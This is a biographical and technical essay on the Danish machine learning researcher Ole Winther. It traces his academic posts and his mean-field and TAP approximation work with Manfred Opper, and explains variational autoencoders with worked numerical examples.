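# The career of Ole Winther, from statistical physics to machine learning

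## Training, university posts and affiliations

Ole Winther (born 1967) is a Danish machine learning researcher and a professor at the University of Copenhagen and the Technical University of Denmark (DTU). He trained as a physicist and in the 1990s began adapting methods from the physics of disordered magnets to neural networks. He has since worked on deep generative models (neural networks that learn to produce new examples resembling their training data), programs that predict properties of proteins from their sequences, and language models in medicine. He also co-founded two companies, the rare-disease search engine FindZebra and the enterprise-search firm raffle.ai.

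The fullest record of Winther's posts is his CV on the University of Copenhagen's research portal. According to the CV, as of May 2023 he had more than 150 peer-reviewed papers, about 19,700 Google Scholar citations and an h-index of 61 (61 papers with at least 61 citations each).

### Physics in Copenhagen

Winther took a master's degree in physics at the University of Copenhagen in 1994 and a PhD in physics in 1998. His DTU staff page, *Ole Winther*, also lists a bachelor's qualification in computer science, which his CV omits. Neither document gives the title of his thesis or the name of a supervisor.

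During his PhD, Winther worked at CONNECT, the Danish Computational Neural Network Center, at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen. *A mean field algorithm for Bayes learning in large feed-forward neural networks*, a 1996 conference paper he wrote with the physicist Manfred Opper, then at Würzburg, lists CONNECT as his address. In the acknowledgements, they thank the Danish research councils for the natural and technical sciences for supporting the work through CONNECT.

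Danish physicists had been writing about neural networks for some years by then. Brunak and Lautrup had published the book *Neural Networks: Computers with Intuition* in 1990. In *Introduktion til Neurale Netværk*, a Danish-language introduction to the subject, Lautrup wrote that the human brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with some 10,000 connections to others. He wrote that nobody understood how a single experience turns into a vast number of small local changes at those connections, or how those changes add up to a memory.

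Statistical physicists often study how very large numbers of simple interacting parts behave together, as in disordered magnets. Neighbouring atoms in an ordinary magnet all pull each other into line, but in a disordered magnet some pairs tend to point the same way and others opposite ways, with no regular pattern, so no arrangement satisfies every pair. David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick proposed a standard model of such a material in 1975, and two years later Thouless, Anderson and Palmer found equations for the average direction of each atom in it. In 1982 John Hopfield described a network of simplified neurons with the same mathematics, in which the strengths of the connections between neurons replaced the magnetic forces between atoms. Marc Mézard applied the magnet methods to the perceptron, the simplest neural network, in 1989. A physics student in Copenhagen in the early 1990s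 could therefore start on neural networks with tools that physicists had already tested on magnets.

The shared mathematics fits on one line. In a later paper, Opper and Winther's *Tractable approximations for probabilistic models* (2001), the two physicists wrote it as

P(S) = (ρ(S) / Z) · exp( Σ S_i J_ij S_j + Σ S_i θ_i )

where the first sum runs over all pairs of variables and the second over single ones. In a magnet, each S_i is the direction of one atom, J_ij is the force between atoms i and j, and θ_i is the pull of an outside field on atom i. In a learning problem, the S_i are unknown quantities and the observed data determine J and θ. The factor ρ sets which values each variable may take, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Physicists call Z the partition function. Statisticians call it the evidence, because it measures how probable the observed data are under the model.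 Both need it, and both run into the same obstacle, since an exact calculation has to sum over every possible arrangement of the variables.

### The basic concepts, with film ratings as an example

Film recommendation, one of the applications on Winther's DTU page, can illustrate the vocabulary. Suppose that half of a streaming service's viewers like horror films. A viewer who likes them gives any particular horror film a thumbs-up with probability 0.8, and any other viewer does so with probability 0.3. These numbers form a *probabilistic model*, which describes data by a probability distribution rather than a single fixed prediction. Whether a viewer likes horror is a *latent variable*, which the service never observes and has to infer from the ratings.

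Now the viewer gives one horror film a thumbs-up. The probability that this person likes horror rises from 0.5 to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15), or about 0.73. The new probabilities, 0.73 for liking horror and 0.27 for not liking it, are the *posterior distribution*, the probabilities of the unknown quantities given the data. To predict the next rating, the service should average over both possibilities, weighting each by its posterior probability, which gives about 0.66, rather than assume the viewer is a horror fan and answer 0.8. Opper and Winther's 1996 paper uses the same principle for a neural network, where the unknown quantities are the weights and the best prediction is an average over all the settings of the weights that the data leave plausible.

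One yes-or-no latent variable gives only two cases to add up, but 30 yes-or-no tastes that jointly shape every rating give more than a billion combinations, and 300 give more than there are atoms in the observable universe. *Approximate inference* means computing the posterior distribution approximately because the exact sums or integrals are too large. Monte Carlo sampling does this by drawing combinations at random, which can take a very long time. A *mean-field approximation*, which Winther brought from physics, replaces the influence of many interacting variables on one variable with an average influence. This gives a set of equations that a computer can usually solve in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of variables.

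### Lund, DTU and the return to Copenhagen

In 1998 Winther moved to Lund University in Sweden, where he was a postdoctoral fellow in the Complex Systems Group until 2000. The addresses on his papers agree with his CV on this move. Opper and Winther's *Mean field methods for classification with Gaussian processes* (1998) lists him at both Theoretical Physics II in Lund and CONNECT in Copenhagen. Their book chapter *Gaussian Processes and SVM* (1999) lists only his Lund address.

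*Computing with Finite and Infinite Networks*, which Winther wrote alone at Lund, shows what a physicist could contribute to the study of learning. In it he calculated how many examples two kinds of learner need to master a task defined by a large but finite two-layer neural network. One learner was a network of the right size. The other was a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, which in this case was equivalent to a network with infinitely many internal units. He found that the Gaussian process learns simple patterns quickly, but needs on the order of d to the power s examples to learn a pattern that combines s of the d inputs. With ten inputs, a three-way pattern would need about a thousand examples. The finite network learned only the simple part of the task until it had seen about 2.5 examples for each adjustable weight, when the theory predicted a sudden jump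 to the full solution, of the same mathematical type as the freezing of water. His simulations also showed the jump, but did not fully match the theory because the algorithm tended to get stuck in the simpler solution. Radford Neal, who had shown that Bayesian neural networks become Gaussian processes as the number of internal units approaches infinity, had argued that a Bayesian had no reason to limit the size of a network, apart from the computation required. Winther's result was an argument against that view, at least for tasks that a finite network can represent.

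He moved to DTU in 2000 as an assistant research professor in informatics, then held the same rank in its Center for Biological Sequence Analysis until 2001. The second post was his first in biology, the field of his later protein programs. The 2001 paper with Opper reflects the move, listing Winther's addresses as Lund and DTU's Department of Mathematical Modelling in building 321, where his office is today.

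DTU made him an associate professor in 2001. From 2006 he also worked at his old university, the University of Copenhagen, where he led a group at the Bioinformatics Centre. He became a full professor at DTU in 2016 and a professor at Copenhagen as well in 2018. His University of Copenhagen CV also lists visits and sabbaticals at Oxford, Cambridge and the University of California, Santa Cruz, without separate dates, and consulting for companies since 1996.

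The biography on the DTU staff page is out of date, though it is still good evidence for Winther's earlier career. It describes him as a professor at DTU who also leads a bioinformatics group in Copenhagen, but according to his CV he held both roles between 2016 and 2018. It also gives his number of papers as about 100, while the CV has more than 150.

### The two professorships and the Rigshospitalet question

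According to his own web page, Winther holds two professorships. At DTU he is professor in data science and complexity in the Section for Cognitive Systems, part of DTU Compute, the university's department of applied mathematics and computer science. At the University of Copenhagen he is professor in high-dimensional biological data analysis and machine learning in the Section for Computational and RNA Biology, part of the Department of Biology. The University of Copenhagen's staff page, *Ole Winther*, lists the formal rank of the Copenhagen post as "professor with special responsibilities", abbreviated in Danish as professor MSO.

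Both jobs involve research and supervision. The biology post covers the analysis of protein sequences and of gene activity in single cells, while the DTU post is closer to machine learning. The division is loose, and he describes a single research group on his page. According to DTU's research database, he is a supervisor on a PhD project there that runs from January 2025 to the end of 2027. By May 2023 he had supervised or co-supervised more than 25 completed PhDs and over 100 master's projects, and was teaching courses in machine learning and deep learning.

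According to his own account in his University of Copenhagen CV, Winther also initiated what became DTU's bachelor's programme in artificial intelligence and data. The wording suggests that he started a forerunner which others then helped to develop, but the CV includes no dates or names of colleagues.

The sources differ on whether he is also affiliated with Rigshospitalet, the large specialist hospital in Copenhagen. His CV lists the Copenhagen professorship that began in 2018 as a joint post, "UCPH/Rigshospitalet". His profile on Loop, the researcher network of the publisher Frontiers, also lists him as professor at Copenhagen University Hospital, the English name that Rigshospitalet uses (*Ole Winther*). The hospital does not appear on his own page as of January 2026, in his November 2026 profile at the European research network ELLIS (ELLIS's *Ole Winther*), or in the November 2026 staff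 list of the Pioneer Centre for AI, a national research centre, which gives his affiliations as the two universities, raffle.ai and FindZebra. Most likely the hospital shared the post when it began and the link has since lapsed or become nominal, but its present status is uncertain.

### The Pioneer Centre for AI

The Pioneer Centre is Denmark's largest research centre for artificial intelligence. The Danish National Research Foundation's *Pioneer Center for Artificial Intelligence* lists its grant as 352 million kroner for 2021 to 2034. The centre started work in the autumn of 2021 and officially opened in March 2022. According to the university's *The Danish Pioneer Centre for AI marks its official opening*, the Ministry of Higher Education and Science set it up with five universities and several private foundations, including the Carlsberg, Lundbeck and Novo Nordisk foundations. Copenhagen's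 computer science department hosts the centre, and Serge Belongie, who came from Cornell University, directs it.

The centre divides its research among seven groups, which it calls collaboratories, each with two or three leaders from the partner universities. Winther leads the one on learning theory and optimisation together with Christian Igel, a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, according to the Pioneer Centre for AI's front page. The group's programme, in *Learning theory and optimisation*, has four parts:

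- Explainability. The group wants models whose reasoning people can follow, including answers to questions about what would have happened under different conditions.
- Self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from data without human labels. The aim is a mathematical account of when this works and where it fails.
- Novelty detection, meaning the discovery of patterns and anomalies that nobody specified in advance, together with a reliable measure of how uncertain the computer is.
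- Fair AI. The question is which built-in assumptions help a model to generalise from data about people without discriminating among them.

The third item is closest to Winther's training, since a posterior distribution describes how uncertain one should be. However, the programme describes intentions and does not distinguish his part from Igel's.

### From ELLIS Copenhagen to ELLIS Denmark

ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, is a network of more than 2,000 machine learning researchers at 44 sites in 17 countries. Its local units run workshops and take part in a joint programme for PhD students and postdocs, who can have supervisors in more than one country. Researchers from the University of Copenhagen, DTU and the IT University of Copenhagen founded the Copenhagen unit in 2019. Winther's CV lists him as a fellow of the network and head of the unit in 2021.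 An older page, the Pioneer Centre for AI's *ELLIS Unit Copenhagen*, lists him as head of the unit's five-member board, with Belongie, Igel, Lars Kai Hansen of DTU and Sebastian Risi of the IT University.

The unit Winther heads became *ELLIS Unit Denmark* on 1 March 2026, with researchers from Aalborg University, Aarhus University and the University of Southern Denmark as well as the three founding institutions. Older descriptions of his role, including his own page, use the unit's former name. In the announcement, *Advancing European AI Research and Cross-institutional Collaboration*, he gave two reasons for having such a unit. One was to create in Europe the network effects that machine learning has long had in North America. The other was that the field has grown so fast in Denmark that researchers "have not had the time to properly get to know new colleagues".

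### The centre for machine learning in life science

The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder of medical and biological research, gave 30 million kroner for a Center for Basic Machine Learning Research in Life Science, to run from 2021 to 2025. Winther's University of Copenhagen CV lists him as the centre's principal investigator (PI), the person responsible for the grant. His own page lists him as "a co-PI" and gives the centre's name as the Machine Learning for Life Science Center.

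KU BioML, a Copenhagen research group, announced the life-science grant as a joint award to six people: Winther, Aasa Feragen-Hauberg, Søren Hauberg, Jes Frellsen, Anders Krogh and Wouter Boomsma. Elsewhere in the CV, Winther calls himself co-PI on grants that someone else led, such as two chemistry projects under Tejs Vegge. He was therefore probably the formal lead on the life-science grant, while the six ran the centre as equals. His page still listed the centre in January 2026, after the end date in the CV, and it is unclear how long its work will continue.

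The research concerns representations, the internal numerical descriptions that a model builds of its data. A protein sequence, for instance, becomes a list of numbers, and a good representation places proteins with similar functions close together. Winther's profile at the Danish research news site Sciencenews, *Ole Winther*, describes four themes in representation learning for life science, very probably those of the centre. The first is what makes a representation meaningful and which mathematical tools help to achieve that. Another is using geometry to build existing biological knowledge into a representation so that people can understand the result. The third is working with biological data, which often come as trees, graphs or sequences rather than tables. The fourth is including uncertainty in the representation, because the data are noisy.

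## Mean-field methods and Gaussian processes with Manfred Opper

Winther wrote a series of papers with the physicist Manfred Opper between 1996 and 2016. Opper had worked on the theory of learning since at least 1991, when he and David Haussler calculated how well an ideal Bayesian learner should do on a simple neural network. He had moved from Würzburg to Aston University in Birmingham by 1998 and to Southampton by 2005.

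Opper and Winther both worked on approximating the average over the posterior distribution that the best Bayesian prediction requires. One way to avoid slow random sampling was to approximate the posterior as Gaussian. They pointed out that this approximation may fail when there are about as many weights as examples, or when the output jumps abruptly as the weights change, as it does in a network whose only outputs are yes and no.

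Opper and Winther started with the perceptron, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the sum. Their main step was to leave out one training example. The weighted sum for that example then consists of many small, nearly independent contributions, so it should be close to Gaussian, and a Gaussian is fully described by its mean and variance. They could calculate the mean, but for the variance they had to assume that they knew how the inputs were distributed, for example that the inputs were uncorrelated and all had the same spread. In simulations with 50 such inputs, the algorithm's error agreed well with the theoretical curve for an infinitely large perceptron. Real data rarely meet the assumption, which they called their main problem and spent much of the next five years removing.

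### Three mean-field approximations

The general setting is again the formula for P(S) that magnets and learning problems share, in which J_ij is the coupling between variables i and j and θ_i is the outside pull on variable i. Let m_i be the average of S_i. If every variable is either +1 or −1, the averages approximately satisfy

m_i = tanh( θ_i + Σ_j J_ij m_j − V_i m_i )

where the function tanh turns the total pull on a variable into an average between −1 and +1. The three approximations below differ only in V_i, the reaction term.

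**Naive mean field** sets V_i to zero, and so feeds the neighbours' averages back to S_1 as if they were independent of it. But those averages already include some of S_1's influence, because S_1 pulls its neighbours up when it points up.

**Conventional TAP**, the equations of Thouless, Anderson and Palmer, subtracts the echo. If variable i is removed, the other variables still exert a combined pull at the empty place, which physicists call a cavity. V_i is the variance of that pull. Putting the variable back shifts the average pull by V_i m_i, so the equations subtract that amount. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick magnet, where the couplings are independent random numbers, V_i is the typical sum of a variable's squared couplings times the average variance of the variables. Hopfield's network needs a different expression because its couplings have a different distribution, and someone with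 real data does not know which expression to use.

**Adaptive TAP** computes V_i from the actual couplings. Opper and Winther published it in general form in 2001. It works as follows:

1. For any trial values of V_i, the equation above gives the averages, and hence each variable's variance. For a ±1 variable the variance is 1 − m_i².
2. The same equation shows how far each average moves after a small change in the outside pull on any variable. These responses form the matrix (Λ − J)⁻¹, where Λ is a diagonal matrix with entries V_i + 1/(1 − m_i²).
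3. According to a theorem of statistical physics, a variable's response to a pull on itself equals its variance. The right V_i are therefore those for which the diagonal of the matrix agrees with the variances from step 1.

A case with two ±1 variables is small enough to check by hand. This example uses Opper and Winther's equations but is not from their papers. Suppose the coupling is J = 0.5 and the outside pull on each variable is θ = 0.2. The exponential in the formula is then exp(0.5·S_1·S_2 + 0.2·S_1 + 0.2·S_2), which gives the four arrangements the weights e^0.9 = 2.4596 (both up), e^0.1 = 1.1052 (both down) and e^−0.5 = 0.6065 (one up and one down, twice). The weights sum to 4.7778, so the exact average of either variable is (2.4596 − 1.1052) / 4.7778, or about 0.283.

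Naive mean field solves m = tanh(0.2 + 0.5m). Starting from zero and inserting each result back into the equation gives 0.197, 0.290, 0.332 and eventually 0.365, which is far too high.

For adaptive TAP, let v be the variance, 1 − m². The diagonal of the inverse matrix is Λ / (Λ² − 0.25), and setting this equal to v gives V = (√(1 + v²) − 1) / (2v). Solving this with m = tanh(0.2 + (0.5 − V)m) gives V of about 0.196 and an average m of about 0.277. The table also includes conventional TAP with the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick expression, which here is V = 0.25(1 − m²).

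| Method | Reaction term V | Average of each variable |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sum | – | 0.283 |
| Naive mean field | 0 | 0.365 |
| Conventional TAP | 0.233 | 0.264 |
| Adaptive TAP | 0.196 | 0.277 |

This test is unfavourable for TAP because the pull in the cavity is close to Gaussian only when many weak influences add up, and here each variable has a single neighbour. Adaptive TAP also estimates the covariance of the two variables, giving 0.361 against an exact value of 0.412, while naive mean field treats them as independent.

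Opper and Winther showed that adaptive TAP gives the same results as the established theory of disordered magnets when the number of variables goes to infinity. This holds for a large class of random couplings, including those of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick and Hopfield models.

### Gaussian process classification and the Sonar data

Opper and Winther had already used a correction of this kind in 1998, for classification with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. In classification, the function gives every input x a hidden score f(x), and the label is the sign of the score. A covariance function k sets how strongly the scores of two inputs vary together, which is usually more strongly for similar inputs. For instance, if a new sonar echo resembles several echoes from mines, its score will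 probably have the same sign as theirs.

The training labels rule out every combination of scores with a wrong sign. What remains of the Gaussian distribution is no longer Gaussian, and averaging over it requires an integral with as many dimensions as there are training examples. The average score nevertheless has a simple form:

⟨f(x)⟩ = Σ_i k(x, x_i) y_i α_i

where y_i is the label of training example i, +1 or −1, and the mean-field equations determine the weights α_i. In a 1999 book chapter, Opper and Winther showed that in the naive version an example gets a larger weight the harder its label is to predict from the others. If the model allows for wrong labels, the weight falls again for the very hardest examples, because the algorithm treats them as probable errors.

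The TAP version requires the reaction term, which Opper and Winther derived in 1998 without any assumption about the inputs. They used an argument by the physicists Parisi and Potters that the form of this term does not depend on the kind of variable. They could therefore calculate it for an exactly solvable model and apply the result to classification.

They tested both methods on the Sonar data set, where the task is to tell metal mines from rocks by their echoes, using 104 training examples with 60 inputs each. With the better of two covariance functions, TAP and naive mean field both had a test error of 0.077. The best two-layer neural network in Gorman and Sejnowski's original study had an error of 0.096 ± 0.018, so the Gaussian process's lead was only slightly larger than the variation in the network's error. With the other covariance function, naive mean field had an error of 0.154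 and TAP 0.183, so TAP's reaction term did not improve the predictions on these data.

TAP could also estimate its own leave-one-out error, the error rate found by predicting each training example from all the others. Calculating this error normally means retraining the model for every example, 104 times for the Sonar data. The TAP equations already contain the pull on each variable with that variable removed, so a single run gives an estimate. Both the estimate and the exact value were 0.212. A similar estimate for naive mean field also matched its exact value, 0.221. The exact TAP value came from running the same algorithm on the remaining examples, so the agreement shows that the equations are self-consistent, not that they reproduce the true posterior distribution. The estimate was also well above the test error of 0.077, a gap Opper and Winther attributed to a hard training set and an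 easy test set.

In 2001 Opper and Winther returned to the Sonar data with a different model, a single-layer network with noise, to compare adaptive and conventional TAP. The exact count of leave-one-out errors was 33 in 104 examples for both methods. Adaptive TAP estimated 33, while conventional TAP, which assumed independent inputs, estimated 41. The difference matters because researchers use such estimates to choose a model's settings.

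### Support vector machines and further data sets

The main rival in the late 1990s was the support vector machine, a classifier that uses the boundary with the widest gap between two classes. Its predictions have the same form as the weighted sum above. In the 1999 chapter, Opper and Winther derived it as the most probable solution of a modified Gaussian process model. In the modified model, the probabilities of the two labels no longer add up to one. They concluded that anyone who wants probabilities with the predictions should use the Gaussian process.

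They compared naive mean field for Gaussian processes with a support vector machine on 683 breast tumours from Wisconsin, each described by nine measurements. Naive mean field misclassified 20 tumours and the support vector machine 21. Naive mean field took one second of computing time and the support vector machine four, but with the leave-one-out estimate included, they took 16 and five seconds. The naive mean-field estimate required inverting a matrix covering all 614 training examples, while the support vector machine needed only the 272 examples that defined its boundary. The time for the inversion grows with the cube of the number of examples, which was a serious handicap for large data sets.

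The fullest account of the method is *Gaussian processes for classification* (Opper and Winther, 2000), a 30-page article in *Neural Computation*. In tests on three small benchmark data sets, choosing the settings by the leave-one-out estimate gave results as good as the best then available, and the estimates were again extremely close to the exact values. One of the sets was very probably the Pima Indians diabetes data, since Csató, Fokoué and colleagues, in *Efficient Approaches to Gaussian Process Classification*, cite the article for between 63 and 75 errors on that set's 332 test cases.

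Winther also co-wrote that paper, which used simpler mean-field methods and chose the model's settings by its evidence, the probability the model assigns to the observed data. Naive mean field made 62 errors on the diabetes data, and a related method, with settings tuned by its own version of the evidence, made 72. With the same settings, the two methods differed by at most two errors, so the settings mattered more than the approximation. Csató and colleagues warned against drawing firm conclusions from one data set.

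### The relation to expectation propagation

Thomas Minka, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, derived the same equations in a different way. He called his method expectation propagation, which is now the better-known name for this family of approximations. It treats the posterior distribution as a product of terms, one for each observation, and replaces each difficult term with a simple one, for example a Gaussian. The algorithm then swaps one simple term for the exact one and finds the Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the result, which gives a better simple term. It cycles through all the terms until they stop changing, usually after four or five rounds.

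In his thesis, *A family of algorithms for approximate Bayesian inference* (2001), Minka described Opper and Winther's algorithm for Gaussian processes as new and accurate, and showed that it is a special case of his own algorithm, expectation propagation. In *Expectation Propagation for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2001), he compared the two on a small classification problem. Both converged to the same solution, but expectation propagation did so faster and without requiring the user to choose a step size, which controls how far each update moves.

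Opper and Winther's version came first for Gaussian processes, while Minka's was easier to run and covered more kinds of model, including mixtures and sparse networks of discrete variables. Csató, Opper and Winther then connected the two in *TAP Gibbs Free Energy, Belief Propagation and Sparsity*. They derived adaptive TAP from an approximate free energy, whose minimum gives both the averages and the evidence. They found that updating one variable at a time generalises Minka's algorithm to any model in which the variables interact in pairs. In a test on separating mixed signals, this sequential algorithm reached the required accuracy after seven sweeps on average, while the older parallel one had not reached it after 100. They also found a way to keep only a small set of representative examples, which reduces the computation needed for the large matrix. In a toy problem, 10 of 500 data points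 were enough to recover the shape of the distribution.

Opper and Winther wrote in a 2005 footnote that machine learning researchers had somewhat overlooked adaptive TAP because its most detailed description had appeared only in physics journals, in a form "not very accessible to a general audience". By then, Winther had nevertheless applied it with Pedro Højen-Sørensen and Lars Kai Hansen to recovering independent sources from mixed signals, and with Thomas Fabricius to separating the overlapping transmissions of mobile phone users. Opper and other colleagues had used it to estimate winds from satellite radar measurements.

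### Limits and later corrections

Opper and Winther acknowledged the method's limits. The equations sometimes did not converge, and in 1998 they had to rescale the Sonar inputs because some runs on the raw data failed for this reason. They also had no estimate of the approximation's error. The derivation assumes that the plausible arrangements of the variables form one connected group. In a glassy system, such as a disordered magnet at low temperature, they split into many separate groups, and an average over one group gives little information about the others. The matrix of responses can then have negative eigenvalues, which serve as a warning because they would mean negative variances.

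The work on convergence led to a more general method, which they introduced in *Expectation Consistent Free Energies for Approximate Inference* (2004), by Opper and Winther, and developed in full a year later. Opper and Winther (2005), in *Expectation Consistent Approximate Inference*, use two imperfect approximations of the same distribution. One respects the allowed values, such as +1 and −1, but ignores the correlations between variables. The other is a Gaussian, which includes the correlations but ignores the allowed values. The method adjusts both until they agree on chosen quantities, usually the mean and variance of each variable. The free energy is then approximately

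−ln Z ≈ −ln Z_q − ln Z_r + ln Z_s

where Z_q and Z_r belong to the two approximations. Z_s belongs to a simple distribution with the same means and variances, and the last term removes what the first two count twice. Matching only means and variances gives adaptive TAP. A stronger version also treats some of the couplings exactly, namely the strongest ones that can be chosen without forming a loop. This version would solve the two-variable example above exactly, since its only coupling cannot form a loop.

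They tested both versions on networks of 16 variables, small enough to compute the exact answer. The table shows the average error in the estimated probability that a variable is +1, for two of the twelve types of problem. Loopy belief propagation, a standard method at the time, passes messages between neighbouring variables. The log-determinant method replaces the problem with an easier optimisation.

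| Method | All variables connected, mixed couplings | 4-by-4 grid, strong attractive couplings |
|---|---|---|
| Loopy belief propagation | 0.055 | 0.520 |
| Log-determinant | 0.021 | 0.042 |
| Means and variances matched | 0.022 | 0.177 |
| Strongest loop-free couplings exact | 0.015 | 0.0002 |

The stronger version had the lowest error on all twelve types. The simple version, equivalent to adaptive TAP, was always more accurate than belief propagation but often less accurate than the log-determinant method when the couplings were strong. On the harder problems its fast algorithm converged in only 80 to 90 per cent of cases. For the rest, Opper and Winther used a slower algorithm with two nested loops, which is certain to converge if a particular cost function has a lower limit. This took one to two seconds, while an exact calculation with 16 variables took half a second. The approximation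 saves time only in larger problems, because its running time grows with the cube of the number of variables while the time for the exact calculation doubles with every variable added.

*Perturbative Corrections for Approximate Inference in Gaussian Latent Variable Models*, which Opper and Winther wrote with the machine learning researcher Ulrich Paquet, provided the error estimate in 2013. Expectation propagation matches means and variances but discards finer details of the distribution. The three worked out the effect of those details as a series of corrections. According to the abstract on Winther's page, the first-order correction is zero, and the time needed to compute the second-order correction grows only with the square of the number of variables. A large correction is also a sign that the original answer is unreliable, and Opper and Winther had proposed using corrections for this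 purpose in 2005.

Burak Çakmak joined them for a 2016 paper on why the iteration converges or fails, *A Theory of Solving TAP Equations for Ising Models with General Invariant Random Matrices*. Simply inserting each result back into the equations leaves traces of earlier steps in later ones. The three calculated these traces for a broad class of random couplings and subtracted them. The corrected iteration converges to the TAP solution if the system meets a stability condition known from the theory of disordered magnets. Glassy systems violate this condition, so the work did not remove the oldest of the three limits.

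*Learning and Free Energy in Expectation Consistent Approximate Inference* (Fletcher, 2016) combined the 2005 method with a standard procedure for learning a model's unknown parameters from data. Winther still listed Gaussian processes and expectation propagation among his interests in January 2026, but nearly all the papers from 2016 onwards that he selected for the same page are about deep neural networks, mostly variational autoencoders, in which a network learns to do the approximate inference.

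## Deep generative models, protein prediction and doctoral students

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two neural networks that are trained together. The encoder takes an observation, such as an image, and outputs a probability distribution over its latent variables, usually a Gaussian with a separate mean and variance for each variable. The decoder turns values of the latent variables into a distribution over images. To generate a new image, one draws random latent values and runs only the decoder. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced the method in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), and Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra published a very similar one early in 2014.

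### The lower bound

Training should make the observed data as probable as possible, but the exact probability is again too costly to compute. A VAE therefore maximises a lower bound on its logarithm:

ln p(x) ≥ E_q[ ln p(x|z) ] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

Here x is the observation, z is the set of latent variables, q is the encoder's distribution and p(z) is the prior, the distribution of the latent variables before any data. The first term, the reconstruction term, measures how probable the decoder makes the original observation, averaged over latent values drawn from q. The second term penalises the encoder for differing from the prior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

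The film example from the first section shows how the two terms trade off. Horror fans give a thumbs-up with probability 0.8 and other viewers with probability 0.3. The exact log probability of a thumbs-up is ln 0.55, or −0.598. The table gives the bound for three encoders that assign different probabilities to the viewer liking horror.

| Encoder's probability | Reconstruction term | Divergence from the prior | Lower bound |
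|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.714 | 0 | −0.714 |
| 0.727 (true posterior) | −0.491 | 0.107 | −0.598 |
| 0.9 | −0.321 | 0.368 | −0.689 |

The overconfident encoder reconstructs the rating best, but its divergence term lowers the bound by more than the better reconstruction raises it. The bound equals the exact value only when the encoder's distribution matches the true posterior. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) shows that the gap is always the divergence between these two distributions. Raising the bound can therefore improve both the model and the inference.

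Training requires calculating how a small change in each weight alters the bound, but a random draw in the middle interrupts that calculation. Kingma and Welling therefore write the draw as z = μ + σε, where μ and σ are the encoder's mean and standard deviation and ε is noise from a fixed distribution. A change in μ or σ then has a definite effect on z.

A VAE has much in common with the approximations Winther had worked on with Opper. It also approximates the evidence, and its usual encoder makes a mean-field approximation by treating the latent variables as independent of each other once the observation is known. The TAP equations and expectation propagation are solved iteratively for each new problem, and older variational methods ran a separate optimisation for every observation. A VAE's encoder instead learns from all the observations at once and then handles a new one in a single pass,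 which makes very large data sets practical. But the usual encoder also brought back the independence assumption, and several of Winther's papers from 2016 are attempts to loosen it.

### Ladder variational autoencoders

Stacking several layers of latent variables, each depending on the layer above, can describe more complicated data. In practice, the upper layers of an ordinary VAE tend to stop carrying information, because the divergence term pulls each variable towards its prior, often before the variable has learned anything useful. *Ladder Variational Autoencoders* (Sønderby, Raiko and colleagues, 2016) reported that variables that collapse early stay inactive for the rest of training.

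An ordinary encoder works upwards from the image, layer by layer, without using the decoder. In the ladder version, an upward pass first computes the mean and variance that the image suggests for each layer. A downward pass then combines these with the mean and variance that the generative model predicts from the layer above, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller variance:

mean = (m₁/v₁ + m₂/v₂) / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

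If the estimate from the image is 2 with variance 1 and the estimate from the layer above is 0 with variance 3, the combined estimate is 1.5 with variance 0.75. This is the rule for multiplying two Gaussians, which expectation propagation also uses. The encoder now only has to correct the generative model's prediction instead of learning everything separately. The idea came from the earlier Ladder Network. *Semi-Supervised Learning with Ladder Networks* (2015) had suggested combining that design with VAEs, and Tapani Raiko co-authored both papers.

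Sønderby and colleagues also used two training aids, warm-up and batch normalisation. Warm-up starts with the reconstruction term alone and gradually adds the divergence, which in their main tests took the first 200 of 2,000 passes through the data. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside the networks. The table shows the effect for models with five layers of latent variables on OMNIGLOT, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The score is the average log probability of a test image, so an increase of one point makes an image about 2.7 times as probable.

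| Model | Test score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | −110.46 |
| With batch normalisation | −105.45 |
| With batch normalisation and warm-up | −102.48 |
| Ladder VAE with both | −102.11 |

Most of the gain came from the training aids. On the handwritten digits of the MNIST data set, the ladder raised the lower bound on the log probability from −87.49 for the best ordinary VAE to −85.23. A more exact estimate of the log probability improved less, from −82.74 to −82.12. The ladder model used all five layers, while the ordinary VAE stopped improving after three, even with both aids. But on photographs of toys, neither model gained from more than three layers.

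### Learning what makes two images similar

Another weakness is that the reconstruction term usually compares images pixel by pixel. If a face moves slightly to the left, many pixels change, although a person would barely notice. *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues, 2015; conference version 2016) replaced this comparison with one that a second kind of model had learned.

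That model was a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. Larsen and colleagues used a single network as both the VAE's decoder and the GAN's generator. Training works as follows:

1. The encoder and decoder reconstruct a real image.
2. The original and the reconstruction both pass through the discriminator. The reconstruction error is the squared difference between their features in one of its hidden layers, so it depends on things like texture and facial parts.
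3. The decoder learns both to reduce this error and to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.
4. The discriminator learns only from the task of separating real images from generated ones. If it also learned from the reconstruction error, it could bring the error to zero by giving every image the same features.

They trained the model on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. A plain VAE drew the middle of a face sharply but blurred the rest, while the combined model gave sharper images with more natural textures. Faces could also be edited by arithmetic on their latent values. Subtracting the average values for faces without glasses from those for faces with glasses gives a direction, and adding that direction to another face's values puts glasses on that face. These edits also reflected correlations in the data, so making a face male tended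 to add a moustache.

To compare the models, the team generated faces from lists of attributes and had a separate network predict the attributes from the images. The mean squared error was 22.4 for the combined model, 27.6 for a plain VAE and 27.9 for a plain GAN, compared with 14.2 for real photographs. But the combined model did far worse than a plain VAE when they measured the probability of images pixel by pixel. They had also hoped that the learned features would help classify images when few labels were available, though the results were not competitive.

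### Other generative models and what overtook them

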